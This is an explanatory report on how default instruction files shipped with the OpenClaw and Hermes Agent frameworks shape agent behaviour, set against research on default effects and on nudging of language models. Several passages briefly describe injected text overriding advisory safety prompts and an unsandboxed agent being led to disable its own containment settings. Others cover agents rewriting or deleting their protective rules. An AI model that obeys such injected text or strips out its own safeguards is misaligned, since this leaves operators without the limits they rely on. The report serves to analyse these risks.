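# How shipped defaults in open agent frameworks shape the values agents run with

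## What open agent frameworks ship and how it reaches the model

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained on a vast body of writing to produce text, chooses actions and other software carries them out. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool is any program the model can call, for instance to read a file, send an email or run a command. An agent framework supplies everything around the model: the loop, the tools, a memory and the connections to chat services. An open framework's code is public, so anyone can install it on their own computer, connect it to a model of their choice and change it.

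OpenClaw is the best known of these frameworks. It appeared in November 2025. Pirch and colleagues report that by May 2026 it had more than 360,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, the sixth-highest count there. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, is similar. Both come with prewritten text files that set out who the agent is and how it should speak. OpenClaw's files also cover what the agent should avoid and when it should ask first. These files are shipped defaults, meaning whatever a framework installs or applies when the user chooses nothing.

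The instruction files bear on who sets an agent's values. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study in which twenty researchers probed OpenClaw agents for two weeks, uses "values" to mean only the behavioral tendencies and constraints that come from an agent's configuration, and makes no claim about inner moral commitments. It names two parties who shape these values: the provider, who trains the model, and the owner, who configures the agent through instruction files, permissions and settings. Operator is the more general word for the person who installs and runs an agent. But on the day of installation, the operator has written none of the instruction files. A maintainer, someone who decides what the framework ships, wrote them. In OpenClaw's early days, that was the project's founder, Peter Steinberger. On 21 December 2025, he rewrote the stock text of *AGENTS.md*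 and five companion templates so that new agents would start with "spark, not corporate drone energy."

### What the model reads

A language model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so the framework has to send it everything relevant each time, including the standing instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions. A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are word fragments of about four characters in English. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), an experiment with thirteen OpenClaw agents, lists windows of 200,000 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Claude models, 130,000 for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 128,000 for GPT 5.4. When a session fills the window, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary.

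Pirch and colleagues trace the loop through an everyday request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The request arrives at a gateway, the part of the framework that receives messages from chat services and checks who may talk to the agent. The framework then combines the agent's identity files, its memory and descriptions of its tools into a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that precedes the conversation. The model replies with a request for a tool, here a weather lookup. The framework runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, and it repeats these steps until the model signals that it has finished. A timer can also start the loop without a message. In the version Shapira and colleagues ran, a timer did so every 30 minutes by default.

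The identity files enter this process as text, which the model may not follow. Pirch and colleagues describe them as suggestions that steer the model's output, and warn that later material in the same context can override any security guidance in them. That material could be a web page the agent reads halfway through a task. With an enforced setting, software applies the limit whether or not the model follows its instructions.

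### One OpenClaw installation, step by step

The operator runs a setup command and picks a model. According to OpenClaw's manual page *Agent workspace*, setup creates a folder, by default `~/.openclaw/workspace`, and copies template files into it, skipping any whose name is already taken. The current release copies AGENTS.md, SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md and BOOTSTRAP.md, which are plain-text files with light formatting. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Agent bootstrapping* also lists TOOLS.md and HEARTBEAT.md. These are seeded files, meaning that the framework copies them once and the copies then belong to the operator. Operators who already have their own files can turn off the copying with one setting.

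If the maintainers improve a template, new installations get the better text, but existing workspaces keep the file they were seeded with. The current edition of OpenClaw's *Agent bootstrapping* describes a starter file that still matches its original after an update has changed the bundled template, and the only consequence it gives is that first-run setup stays pending. Deleting SOUL.md should not ordinarily remove the default either, because OpenClaw recreates missing files from its templates at the start of a turn.

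The first conversation comes next and follows a script in BOOTSTRAP.md, which the manual reproduces in OpenClaw's *BOOTSTRAP.md template*. The agent asks what the user would like to call it but must not suggest a name. It describes its own "vibe" in one short line, which the user can veto or adjust once, and picks an emoji. If it has an image tool, it draws four avatars and lets the user choose. Last, it goes through software add-ons that setup matched to the user's apps and asks whether the user wants the minimal set or maximum convenience.

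The script never has the agent ask about limits, such as which actions need approval, what it should keep private or whom it may write to. The add-on question comes closest, since more add-ons let the agent do more, but the script presents it as a matter of convenience. For everything else, the user gets the shipped text and doesn't see it unless they open the files.

Some users will skip even these questions. Under the script, the agent should handle a real request before any introductions: "This file is a ritual, not a gate." OpenClaw treats a workspace as configured and removes BOOTSTRAP.md once SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md or USER.md differs from its template, or once a folder for memory notes exists. An agent that saves a note during its first task could therefore trigger the removal of BOOTSTRAP.md before the introductions begin.

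When the conversation finishes, the agent writes the agreed name, vibe and emoji into IDENTITY.md and also adds the vibe line to SOUL.md. A SOUL.md may therefore differ from the template only by one line that the agent proposed and the user left in place, so counting changed files would overstate how many people had reconsidered the values in them.

From then on, OpenClaw loads the files into every ordinary session. OpenClaw's *System prompt* gives limits of 20,000 characters per file and 60,000 for all the files together. OpenClaw cuts any text beyond these limits and inserts a notice that the agent should read the full file. The files in a fresh installation are well below both limits. *MacAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on Apple computers, includes a captured OpenClaw system prompt of more than 33,000 characters and 675 lines. About 414 of the lines, or roughly three fifths of what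 the model read before the user's first message, came from the workspace templates, of which there were seven at the time. The whole prompt is perhaps 8,000 tokens, a small part of a 200,000-token context window.

An OpenClaw agent can start sub-agents, helper sessions that take over part of a task. These usually receive AGENTS.md but not SOUL.md, so a line written to prevent harm reaches them only if it is in AGENTS.md or the framework's own prompt. Operators and add-on authors can also install a hook, code that runs at a set moment, to replace SOUL.md with another persona as the session loads. The model then reads different text from the file on disk.

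### The text of SOUL.md

SOUL.md, OpenClaw's value file, is a plain-text file that states an agent's priorities, manner and limits and goes into the model's context. The current *SOUL.md template* is around 200 words under four headings and opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone."

Core Truths, the first part, has five entries. The first two are about style, and say that the agent should help without stock pleasantries and should have opinions. Under the third, on resourcefulness, the agent should read the file, check the context and search before asking the user, and "come back with answers, not questions." None of these three entries is protective, and the third somewhat reduces protection, because an agent that asks less gives its user fewer chances to stop it.

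The fourth entry, on earning trust, tells the agent to do what it is asked in full and to "check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for." The second instruction is the most concrete protective line in the file. (OpenClaw has changed the wording since an earlier SOUL.md template.) What it covers depends on what counts as asked for. If a user requests an email to a landlord, the agent need not check again. If a user says "help my project get noticed" and the agent decides that a blog post would help, the line is unclear and the model has to judge. The fifth entry reminds the agent that it is a guest with access to someone's messages, files, calendar and perhaps home, and tells it to be respectful. This entry is meant to be protective, but it names no act to avoid.

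Boundaries has three lines. One is plainly protective: "Don't leak private things into shared or public spaces." Another requires the agent to speak as itself in group chats unless the user asks it to write on their behalf, which helps prevent it from being mistaken for the user. The remaining line bans "half-baked replies" on messaging services and reads mostly as a rule about quality, although a hasty message to the wrong person can also do harm.

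The Vibe section contains only style instructions: be concise, be thorough where it matters, and don't sound like a "corporate drone" or a sycophant.

Under "Continuity", the agent should treat the files as its memory, reading and updating them, because each session starts fresh. The template ends with "This file is yours to evolve." One protective line requires the agent to tell the user if it changes the file, but the agent doesn't need permission first and can change any line in the template, including the protective ones.

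OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends using the file for tone, opinions, humor and boundaries, warns against turning it into a "security policy dump" and directs operating rules to AGENTS.md. It also includes a prompt that users can paste into a chat to have the agent rewrite its own SOUL.md. One of the prompt's eight instructions is to delete every rule that sounds corporate, with this test: "If it could appear in an employee handbook, it doesn't belong here." A rule against leaking private information could easily appear in an employee handbook, so a model that applied the test literally might remove it. The prompt does not exempt the Boundaries part of the file.

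### The other workspace files

AGENTS.md contains most of the working rules. OpenClaw's current *AGENTS.md template* starts with four "Red Lines." The agent should not share private data with people or services the user didn't ask for, and it should confirm destructive or irreversible actions the user did not request. It should check existing system settings before changing them, and prefer moving files to the trash over erasing them. A second passage lets the agent freely read, search, organize and do anything the user asked for, including sending messages and posts, but requires it to ask before taking public or outbound actions the user did not request. AGENTS.md therefore nearly duplicates the main protective rules of SOUL.md, and this copy does reach sub-agents.

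The same file encourages initiative. It suggests checking email, calendar and social mentions two to four times a day, and contacting the user after eight hours of silence, except at night. The agent may commit and push its own changes (save them to a shared code store) without asking. The template also directs the agent to rewrite its own rules by updating AGENTS.md or the relevant skill (a file of instructions for one kind of task) when it learns a lesson, and a closing section invites it to add more.

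OpenClaw's *IDENTITY template* gives IDENTITY.md five fields: name, creature, vibe, emoji and avatar. USER.md describes the person. OpenClaw's *USER template* asks for stable preferences, written as commands that begin with a word such as Always, Never or Prefer, within a 4,000-character limit. A user could add a protective line there, such as "Never send an email without showing me the draft." In practice the agent writes many of these entries itself, based on conversations, so a sentence that looks like the user's instruction may be the model's interpretation of a remark.

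### Hermes Agent

Hermes Agent also has a SOUL.md file, with simpler rules. According to Nous Research's *Personality & SOUL.md*, Hermes creates a starter SOUL.md in its home folder if none exists, and never overwrites an existing one. Hermes scans the file for prompt injection, meaning text crafted to hijack a model, and shortens it if it is too long. It then puts the text first in the system prompt, ahead of guidance on tools, memory and project files, with no added wording around it.

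If SOUL.md is missing, empty or unreadable, Hermes uses an identity written into the program, which begins "You are Hermes Agent, built by Nous Research" and asks for direct replies of fitting length. Helper sessions that skip the context files also get this identity. An operator who empties the file therefore replaces one default with another. Any content in SOUL.md replaces the built-in identity completely, so even a single sentence there removes all of the built-in text.

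Nous Research gives SOUL.md a narrower scope than OpenClaw's template does. Its guide, *Use SOUL.md with Hermes*, recommends that the file cover tone, personality, directness, stylistic habits to avoid and ways of handling uncertainty or disagreement. It does not list limits on action. The guide urges users to edit the file, suggesting that they change a few lines straight away, cut whatever does not fit and add four to eight lines on tone. Hermes also has fourteen ready-made personalities, from "concise" to "pirate," which are also about manner and which users can temporarily lay over SOUL.md.

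Nous Research's *Openclaw Migration* documents an optional add-on that imports a user's SOUL.md from OpenClaw into Hermes, along with memories, skills and lists of permitted commands. Text that OpenClaw's maintainers wrote, and that the user may never have read, can therefore become the opening of a Hermes system prompt, where Hermes will not overwrite it.

### Where values can be fixed

An agent's behavior can take its direction from at least seven layers, and different people control them.

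| Layer | Who controls it | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | The provider of the model | With a new model, or when the operator switches models |
| Built-in prompt | The framework's maintainers | With a software update |
| Seeded files | Maintainers write the template; the operator owns the copy | Updates leave existing copies alone |
| Fetched files | The publisher of the file | Whenever the publisher edits it |
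| Operator edits | The operator | At any time |
| The agent's own edits | The model, within the write access it has | In the course of ordinary work |
| Enforced settings | Maintainers choose the defaults; the operator can change them | By configuration or a software update |

A fetched file is an instruction file that the agent downloads again on a schedule. Agents did this with the instructions for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The file's publisher can change what thousands of agents read without accessing their computers.

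Most operators never see OpenClaw's built-in prompt, which has changed noticeably. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), an October paper on a model for personal devices, reproduces an OpenClaw prompt with a section headed Safety. That section rules out self-preservation and power-seeking, puts human oversight first and tells the agent to "pause and ask" when instructions conflict. OpenClaw's manual currently lists no section with that heading. The nearest equivalent, Care, covers existing settings, passwords and blocked actions, and tells the agent never to bypass restrictions. Elsewhere, the new prompt treats a requested action as authorized if the agent has a tool for it, and does not ask the model to seek extra permission. The maintainers explain that "risk is enforced at runtime, not in prompt prose." An earlier edition of OpenClaw's *System prompt* described the prompt's safety text as advisory.

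Plugins for a model provider can also replace three named sections of the prompt (interaction style, tool use and readiness to act), but not the Care section. With OpenAI's models, a "friendly" manner is on by default. Two people with identical SOUL.md files may therefore run agents with different standing instructions because they chose different models.

The maintainers rely heavily on enforced settings, which in OpenClaw are rules on which tools may run, approval prompts for commands, sandboxing (running the agent's commands in a closed-off environment) and lists of permitted contacts. It is not entirely clear how many of these are on by default, and accounts of sandboxing differ. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports that two releases in the spring of 2026 made sandboxing automatic on computers with the required software. *Lessons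 from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the main session runs outside a sandbox by default. The current manual mentions the sandbox only as applying "when enabled," which fits the second account better. Without a sandbox, an agent typically has all the powers of its user's account and can reach its own program files and configuration. In principle, an attacker's text could lead it to switch off the settings meant to contain it.

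The table is also less clear-cut because agents can edit their own files. Shapira and colleagues note that their agents could modify every workspace file, including the operating instructions. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which examined a June release of the code, reports that the host software controls which files go into the prompt and how much of each, while the model can write what the files contain. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* denied each agent write access to its own SOUL.md to keep its personality from drifting during the experiment. Operators have to add this restriction themselves, since the stock template invites the agent to edit the file.

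No software resolves conflicts among the text layers. Suppose an operator adds a line to SOUL.md requiring approval before every email. The built-in prompt treats a requested email as already authorized, but it also gives user instructions precedence over its general encouragement to act, so the model should follow the operator's line. But the model reads both passages in one long text, and whether it follows the line in a given case also depends on what it learned in training about emails and permission.

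## What research on people's defaults predicts

OpenClaw and Hermes Agent each come with a default value file, and operators can change every word of it. Economists and psychologists have spent decades studying much the same question that this raises, how many people change a default, in pension plans, donor registers and shops. They found that presetting an option increases the share of people who end up with it, which they call the default effect. The effect is often large, but it varies a lot from case to case, and most of the research deals with simple choices rather than pages of text.

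### Why people keep a preset option

In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) use three mechanisms to explain the effects of defaults: ease, endorsement and endowment. These can act together, but they predict different things for a text file that any operator may edit.

Ease favors the default because keeping it takes no effort and changing it takes work. In *The Power of Suggestion*, a study of a company pension plan, Madrian and Shea (2000) divide that work into learning about the alternatives and carrying out the change. Carrying out a change to SOUL.md is easy, since the operator can open the file in any text editor or tell the agent to edit it. Learning is harder, because the operator has to find out that the file exists, guess how a model will respond to a given sentence and think of a better one. If effort is the main obstacle, people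 should edit more as they gain experience, and anything that writes the new text for them, such as OpenClaw's ready-made rewriting prompt, should increase the number of edits.

Endorsement means that people take the preset option as advice from whoever chose it. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which defaults worked less well on people who distrusted the designer. An operator could reasonably suppose that OpenClaw's maintainers know which instructions work, and so keep most of the text even after reading it closely. But someone who has never opened SOUL.md can't take the file's line about unrequested public posts as a recommendation, though they may trust the project in general. On style, both projects also explicitly encourage users to make the file their own rather than keep the default.

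Endowment makes the preset option a reference point. People judge alternatives as gains or losses from it, and losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. An operator who considers deleting the rule against leaking private things would be giving up a protection, whereas adding a rule doesn't feel like a loss. This account predicts that operators will add more than they delete, which makes protective lines more likely to stay. But this prediction also depends on operators knowing what the file contains. Every operator does know how the agent behaves, so after a month of short, blunt replies, that style becomes normal to them.

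When nobody has opened a file, the effort of changing it, or inattention, best explains why its text stays in place without anyone having agreed to it.

### Organ donation

The most famous study of defaults is about organ donation. As Columbia Business School recounts, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein noted in 2003 that 85% of Americans supported donation but only 28% had signed a donor card. They asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. Some imagined moving to a state where residents were not donors unless they signed up (opt-in), and others a state where residents were donors unless they declined (opt-out). The rest had to choose with nothing preset. 42% agreed to donate under opt-in, 82% under opt-out, and 79% with no preset. Switching took one mouse click, so physical effort can't explain much of the gap.

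Johnson and Goldstein compared consent to organ donation across European countries. In the opt-in countries, between 4% (Denmark) and 28% (the Netherlands) of people counted as consenting. The Dutch figure came after an education campaign and more than 12 million letters asking people to register. In the opt-out countries, the share ranged from 86% in Sweden to more than 99.9% in Austria.

Consent rates, the numbers usually cited in talks about defaults, overstate the effect of opt-out organ donation policies. They count everyone who has not objected, including people who have never heard of the register. Johnson and Goldstein compared actual donations between 1991 and 2001, adjusting for religion, education and transplant facilities, and found 16.4 donors per million people in opt-out countries and 14.1 elsewhere. That increase of about 16% is worthwhile but much smaller than the gap in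 consent rates. Families can object, and hospitals need the staff and equipment to use the organs, so *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a review of the field, treats presumed consent as one factor among many.

Researchers could make the same mistake with value files. A survey that counted unedited copies of SOUL.md would include every user who left the file alone, whether or not they agreed with it. It would also measure the text in the file rather than what the agent does with it.

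### Pension saving

Madrian and Shea's study is more informative about value files because the default had several parts and employees could change each one separately. They used records from a large American health care and insurance company. Until April 1998, employees who wanted a 401(k), a workplace retirement account, had to sign up, choose a contribution rate between 1% and 15% of pay and divide the money among nine funds. From then on, the company enrolled new employees automatically, at 3% of pay, with everything in a cautious money market fund. They could leave the plan or change the rate or funds at any time.

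Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year before the switch with people hired in the year after, at the same length of service (3 to 15 months). Participation was 37% in the earlier group and 86% in the later one. Among the later hires, 61% were in the plan with both the preset rate and the preset fund, a combination that only 1% of earlier hires had chosen.

Many of the people at 3% would otherwise have saved nothing, but Madrian and Shea found that this didn't explain everyone at that rate. The increase in participation accounted for 48.5% of the new employees, and another 4.4% would probably have chosen 3% anyway. Together that predicts 52.9% at the 3% rate, but the actual figure was 65.1%. So roughly 12 in every 100 new employees would have joined on their own at some other rate, and ended up at 3% because it was preset.

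The default also influenced people who rejected part of it. Among new employees who had changed something, 30% still kept all their money in the money market fund, compared with about 6% of earlier hires. Madrian and Shea offer two explanations. One is anchoring, which means adjusting too little from a starting value. The other is endorsement, which means treating the default as advice. Their evidence for endorsement comes from longer-serving employees who joined the plan after the switch. The company never enrolled these employees automatically, so they had to pick their own funds, yet they were much more likely to pick the money market fund than colleagues who had joined before it. Inertia can't explain this, so they had probably taken the default as advice.

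This research suggests that an operator who rewrites the Vibe section of SOUL.md will often leave the Boundaries section unchanged. It also suggests that the template's wording could appear in files people write from scratch, if they consult the template for guidance.

The inertia faded slowly. Among participants hired under automatic enrollment, the share still on every default fell from 92% to 57% over the first 15 months. Lower-paid employees were more likely to stay on the full default, with 74% of those earning under $20,000 doing so, against 30% of those earning $70,000 to $79,000. The study covers a single company whose staff was 78% female, and it compares successive groups of employees rather than randomly assigned ones. But slight differences in who was hired can hardly explain a gap between 37% and 86%. A change in waiting periods that took effect on the same day seems to have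 made almost no difference.

Participation rose, but the average contribution among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. Across all employees, including those who saved nothing, the average still rose from about 2.7% to 3.8%. But under the old system, people kept joining over the years, usually at higher contribution rates. The published version of Madrian and Shea's paper, as quoted in Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011), reports simulations in which automatic enrollment may lower total savings after only a few years. In *For Better or For Worse*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues found a similar trade-off at three large firms, where participation exceeded 85% but employees tended to stay at a low savings rate.

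A weak default can do harm by displacing something better. A vague protective line in a value file may help an operator who would have written nothing, but an operator who would otherwise have written a strict one may settle for it.

### How large the effect is, and whether to believe it

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-out with opt-in arrangements. The pooled effect was a Cohen's d of 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), meaning the group averages differed by 0.68 times the typical spread of individual scores. In the studies with a yes-or-no outcome, presetting an option raised the share of people who ended up with it by an average of 27 percentage points.

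Default effects varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten showed no significant effect and two went significantly in the wrong direction. Sampling error could explain only about 2% of the variation between results. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this spread with earlier writing that called default effects "both powerful and law-like." Defaults worked better in consumer decisions and probably worse in environmental ones, possibly because people hold firmer views about the environment, but these categories explained little of the spread.

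To test the three mechanisms, two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger them. Studies rated higher on endorsement or endowment tended to have larger effects, but studies rated higher on ease did not. Effort may still matter, because the ratings were rough and few of the studies made switching truly laborious. Chile, by contrast, once changed its opt-out procedure for organ donors from ticking a box to supplying a notarized statement. Finding a hidden folder and changing a file takes an operator more effort than ticking a box but less than supplying a notarized statement.

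Researchers also dispute whether the published record can be trusted at all. Journals prefer striking results, so small studies that find a large effect by luck get published while those with duller results do not. This publication bias inflates any average taken over published work. Mertens and colleagues conducted the most comprehensive review of nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* reports that the review drew on over 200 studies and over 440 effects, and *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a recent review, gives the pooled effect as d = 0.43.

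Mertens and colleagues acknowledged moderate publication bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) replied in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* that no evidence of an effect remained once the bias was properly corrected for. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) objected on different grounds in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

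Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared nudges in academic journals with large trials run by "nudge units," the teams that apply such methods for governments and other bodies. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* reports that the average impact was 8.7% in the academic studies and 1.4% in the nudge units' trials. Publication bias may explain much of the difference.

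The pooled figure covers nudges as different as reworded labels, smaller plates and comparisons with the neighbors, so it is little guide to how much of this criticism applies to defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues ran their own checks on the default studies alone. One estimated that eight results were missing and that adding them would raise the average to 0.80, so large effects were, if anything, underreported. They advise caution with another of their tests, because such checks can mislead when results vary as widely as these do. Madrian and Shea's data are better evidence for the default effect, because they come from a company's own payroll records and show a difference far too big to be due to chance in sampling. Defaults can plainly have large effects, but no one should expect the 27-point average to carry over to a new setting such as a value file.

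### Does almost nobody change the settings?

The share of people who keep a default varies, so the common claim in software design that almost nobody changes the settings is only partly true. Columbia Business School points out that everyone who clicks "next" through a quick installation is accepting defaults. But in the company Madrian and Shea studied, almost no participants had changed anything in the first weeks, and more than four in ten had a year later. In Sweden about 14% of people had opted out of organ donation, while in Austria hardly anyone had.

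OpenClaw operators have chosen to install an agent on their own machine and connect it to a model, so they are probably more willing than most people to open a text file. But people who are willing to tinker aren't necessarily interested in the agent's values, and they can spend a weekend on chat connections and add-ons without reading SOUL.md. Direct counts of edits to instruction files, discussed later, are a better guide than any general rule about settings.

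### A page of text is not a switch

Madrian and Shea thought the pension plan, with its 15 contribution rates and nine funds, was complicated enough to make people put off deciding. A value file can contain any sentence, so an operator who dislikes a line has no menu of replacements to pick from. That should make operators more likely to keep the shipped text. Free text also makes it easy to change only part of the file, and nothing in the file marks which lines matter most.

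An employee can see 3% deducted from their pay each month, but the effects of a value file are much harder to see. Instructions about tone affect every reply, so an operator who finds the agent too chatty sees the problem constantly. The rule about checking before unrequested public actions has a visible effect only when the agent is about to take one. If the rule is missing, the operator notices nothing until the agent has acted. Operators are therefore likely to adjust style sooner and more often than limits, even if they care more about the limits.

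Measuring a default's effect also requires knowing what people choose without it. Madrian and Shea could call the 61% a default effect because they knew only 1% had picked the same combination unprompted. The equivalent for SOUL.md would be a record of what operators write when they start from an empty page. Many would presumably write something against leaking private information, and for them, keeping the shipped line reflects agreement rather than inertia. This distinction fits research summarized in *Emotion Beyond Bias*, which found that a nudge's effect depends on whether people already wanted the option, but not on whether anyone tells them about the nudge. A notice saying "this text came with the software" might therefore not change much by itself.

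OpenClaw's agent can rewrite its own value file, which has no counterpart in the human studies. A pension default stays in place until the employee acts. If OpenClaw's agent replaces the maintainers' protective lines and the operator does nothing, inertia then preserves the agent's version instead of the original.

A designer who wants to know what users prefer can use active choice, which presets no option and requires the user to decide. The old pension plan did not use active choice, because an employee who did nothing stayed out. *Putting public policy defaults to the test* describes Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's argument that asking everyone about organ donation, with no preset answer, might lead to as many registrations as presumed consent. Johnson and Goldstein's online experiment gives them some support, since 79% agreed to donate when nothing was preset and 82% agreed under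 opt-out.

OpenClaw's first conversation already uses something close to active choice for the agent's name. It could also ask whether the agent should check with the operator before emailing a stranger. The operator would then know that such a rule exists and would have chosen it themselves. But people don't always have an answer ready. When Virginia required its residents to decide about organ donation, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided. Active choice therefore reduces the maintainers' influence but doesn't remove it, because the agent still needs a default when an operator is undecided or impatient.

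### Language models and preset options

Agents often write or revise their own files, so it matters whether language models, like people, tend to keep what is already filled in. Several experiments have tested this.

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gave eight models a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player picks one of several baskets of prizes. The contents are hidden, and the player loses two points for each cell they uncover. In half of the games, the game first offers the player a default basket, the one with the most prizes in total, which they can accept or decline. People chose that basket in 51% of games without the offer and 88% with it. With the offer, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it in 100% of games, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it in around 90%, much like people.

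In this game, taking the default raised the average score of people and models alike, because the default was usually a good basket. Worryingly, most of the models accepted it just as readily when it wasn't the best one. All eight models are now old. The same researchers' later paper, *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (2026), reports that newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can come closer to human levels of sensitivity, but only in some configurations and by using a lot of computing power.

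*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) reports a shopping experiment that is closer to the work agents do. The researchers sent 3,600 agents, running on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to a simulated online grocery. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories, such as milk and pasta. For some agents, the shop had preselected one product in each pair. Each product was preselected equally often, so agents that ignored the preselection would match it half the time.

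With reasoning switched off, agents kept the preselected product 92% of the time. With reasoning set to high, they kept it 86% of the time. The averages conceal big differences between models. High reasoning took Gemini 3.5 Flash from 84% to 48%, which is no better than a coin toss, while Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the default every time. (Reasoning made agents slightly more likely to follow a label saying which product had the most satisfied customers, so it did not protect them from influence in general.)

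The experiment's instruction told each agent to select its "preferred" product, and the imaginary user had expressed no wishes about milk or pasta. An agent with no reason to prefer either product had no reason to undo a selection. The experiment shows that models let a default settle an open question. It does not show whether they would let a default override a user's stated preference, which matters more for value files.

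Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, studied how the wording around a default changes how much it influences models' choices. Seven models each played two games as one member of a group of four, choosing a whole number from 0 to 30. In the extraction game, the model chooses how much to take from a shared resource that loses value as the group takes more. In the contribution game, it chooses how much to contribute to a common good that the group gets only if contributions total at least 60. Some prompts included a number already filled in.

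Rather than collect single answers, the researchers read off the probability that a model assigned to each number. They defined the net pull of a default *d* as

net pull = P(*d* when it is filled in) − P(*d* when nothing is filled in).

A value of 0 means that the default made no difference, and a value of 1 means that it moved the model from never choosing *d* to always choosing it. Four versions of the sentence that presented the number gave these averages:

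| Gist of the sentence | Extraction game | Contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| The number is preselected and you can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| The number is pre-filled; keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| The number is shown by default; select whatever you prefer | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| The system suggests the number; choose the one you prefer | 0.70 | 0.32 |

The permissive wording in the third row weakened the default's effect in both games. Individual models could shift much more than the averages. One default in the extraction game was 26, which no theory of the game supports. Qwen3.5-9B gave it a probability of 0.27 under the first wording, 0.90 under the second, zero under the third and 0.90 under the fourth.

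Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than the choice of model. Their results complicate that a little, because GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B hardly responded to defaults in the contribution game, however they were phrased. The models also answered only once each, immediately and without written reasoning, so the study doesn't show whether the effect would last over weeks of use. The effect was stronger with 31 numbers to choose from than with three. If that pattern extends to free text, where the alternatives are endless, a model revising a value file would probably stay close to the version it was given.

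No model edited its own instructions in these experiments, so applying the results to SOUL.md is an inference. They do suggest that the invitation at the end of OpenClaw's template, "This file is yours to evolve," matters. It is the kind of permissive wording that weakened the influence of a preset number, and it also covers the protective lines. The same model might make different edits if the template let it change the tone but not the Boundaries section.

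## Experiments that change an agent's value file

A shipped value file such as SOUL.md matters only if its text changes what the agent does. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the file and holding everything else constant. Few have done so with OpenClaw, so some of the best evidence comes from coding agents, which read similar instruction files.

### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

The most direct test is *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, by Sarah Wilson and colleagues at Columbia University. They ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week in spring 2026. A timer started a session about every 20 minutes, for roughly 400 sessions per agent. In each session, the agent followed the same seven-step routine: check notifications, read new posts, comment, upvote, follow other agents, write a post if it had something to say, and save a note of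 the visit.

The control agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash with OpenClaw's default files. Four agents used the same model with a rewritten SOUL.md. Another four kept the default files but ran on other models. The last four kept the default SOUL.md but had extra rules at the end of AGENTS.md that set their autonomy high or low and either kept or removed their memory between sessions.

Each rewritten SOUL.md describes a character. Oracle speaks rarely, in single precise sentences, and never asks questions. Explainer unpacks every idea in full. Contrarian offers the view nobody else has voiced, and Mirror adopts the tone of whoever it is talking to.

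The researchers counted the words in each post or comment and the number of Moltbook communities each agent took part in. They measured questions by the number of question marks per sentence, and contradictions by the number of phrases such as "I disagree," "however" and "but" per sentence.

| Agent | What differed from the control | Words per message | Questions (%) | Contradictions (%) | Communities |
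|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 91.93 | 7.81 | 10.84 | 8 |
| Oracle | SOUL.md | 9.30 | 0.00 | 3.20 | 5 |
| Explainer | SOUL.md | 261.47 | 6.17 | 10.59 | 9 |
| Contrarian | SOUL.md | 122.10 | 23.37 | 32.70 | 7 |
| Mirror | SOUL.md | 84.25 | 4.82 | 7.65 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Model | 215.87 | 2.11 | 16.32 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Model | 190.85 | 1.59 | 20.21 | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 | Model | 95.60 | 0.00 | 15.37 | 1 |
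| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Model | 144.48 | 2.64 | 13.62 | 6 |
| Maverick | AGENTS.md: high autonomy, memory | 88.99 | 18.56 | 6.25 | 8 |
| Sentinel | AGENTS.md: low autonomy, memory | 84.50 | 4.95 | 4.84 | 4 |
| Drifter | AGENTS.md: high autonomy, no memory | 66.24 | 5.05 | 5.75 | 5 |
| Ghost | AGENTS.md: low autonomy, no memory | 93.15 | 5.33 | 6.99 | 11 |

Average message length varied 28-fold across the four rewritten SOUL.md files, from 9.30 to 261.47 words. With the default files, it varied 2.3-fold across models, from 91.93 words on Gemini to 215.87 on Opus 4.7. The extra AGENTS.md rules produced only a 1.4-fold range.

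### Is the value file the strongest influence?

Wilson and colleagues conclude that "no configuration layer dominates universally." This fits their data better than their abstract's claim that personality text is "the dominant behavioral lever."

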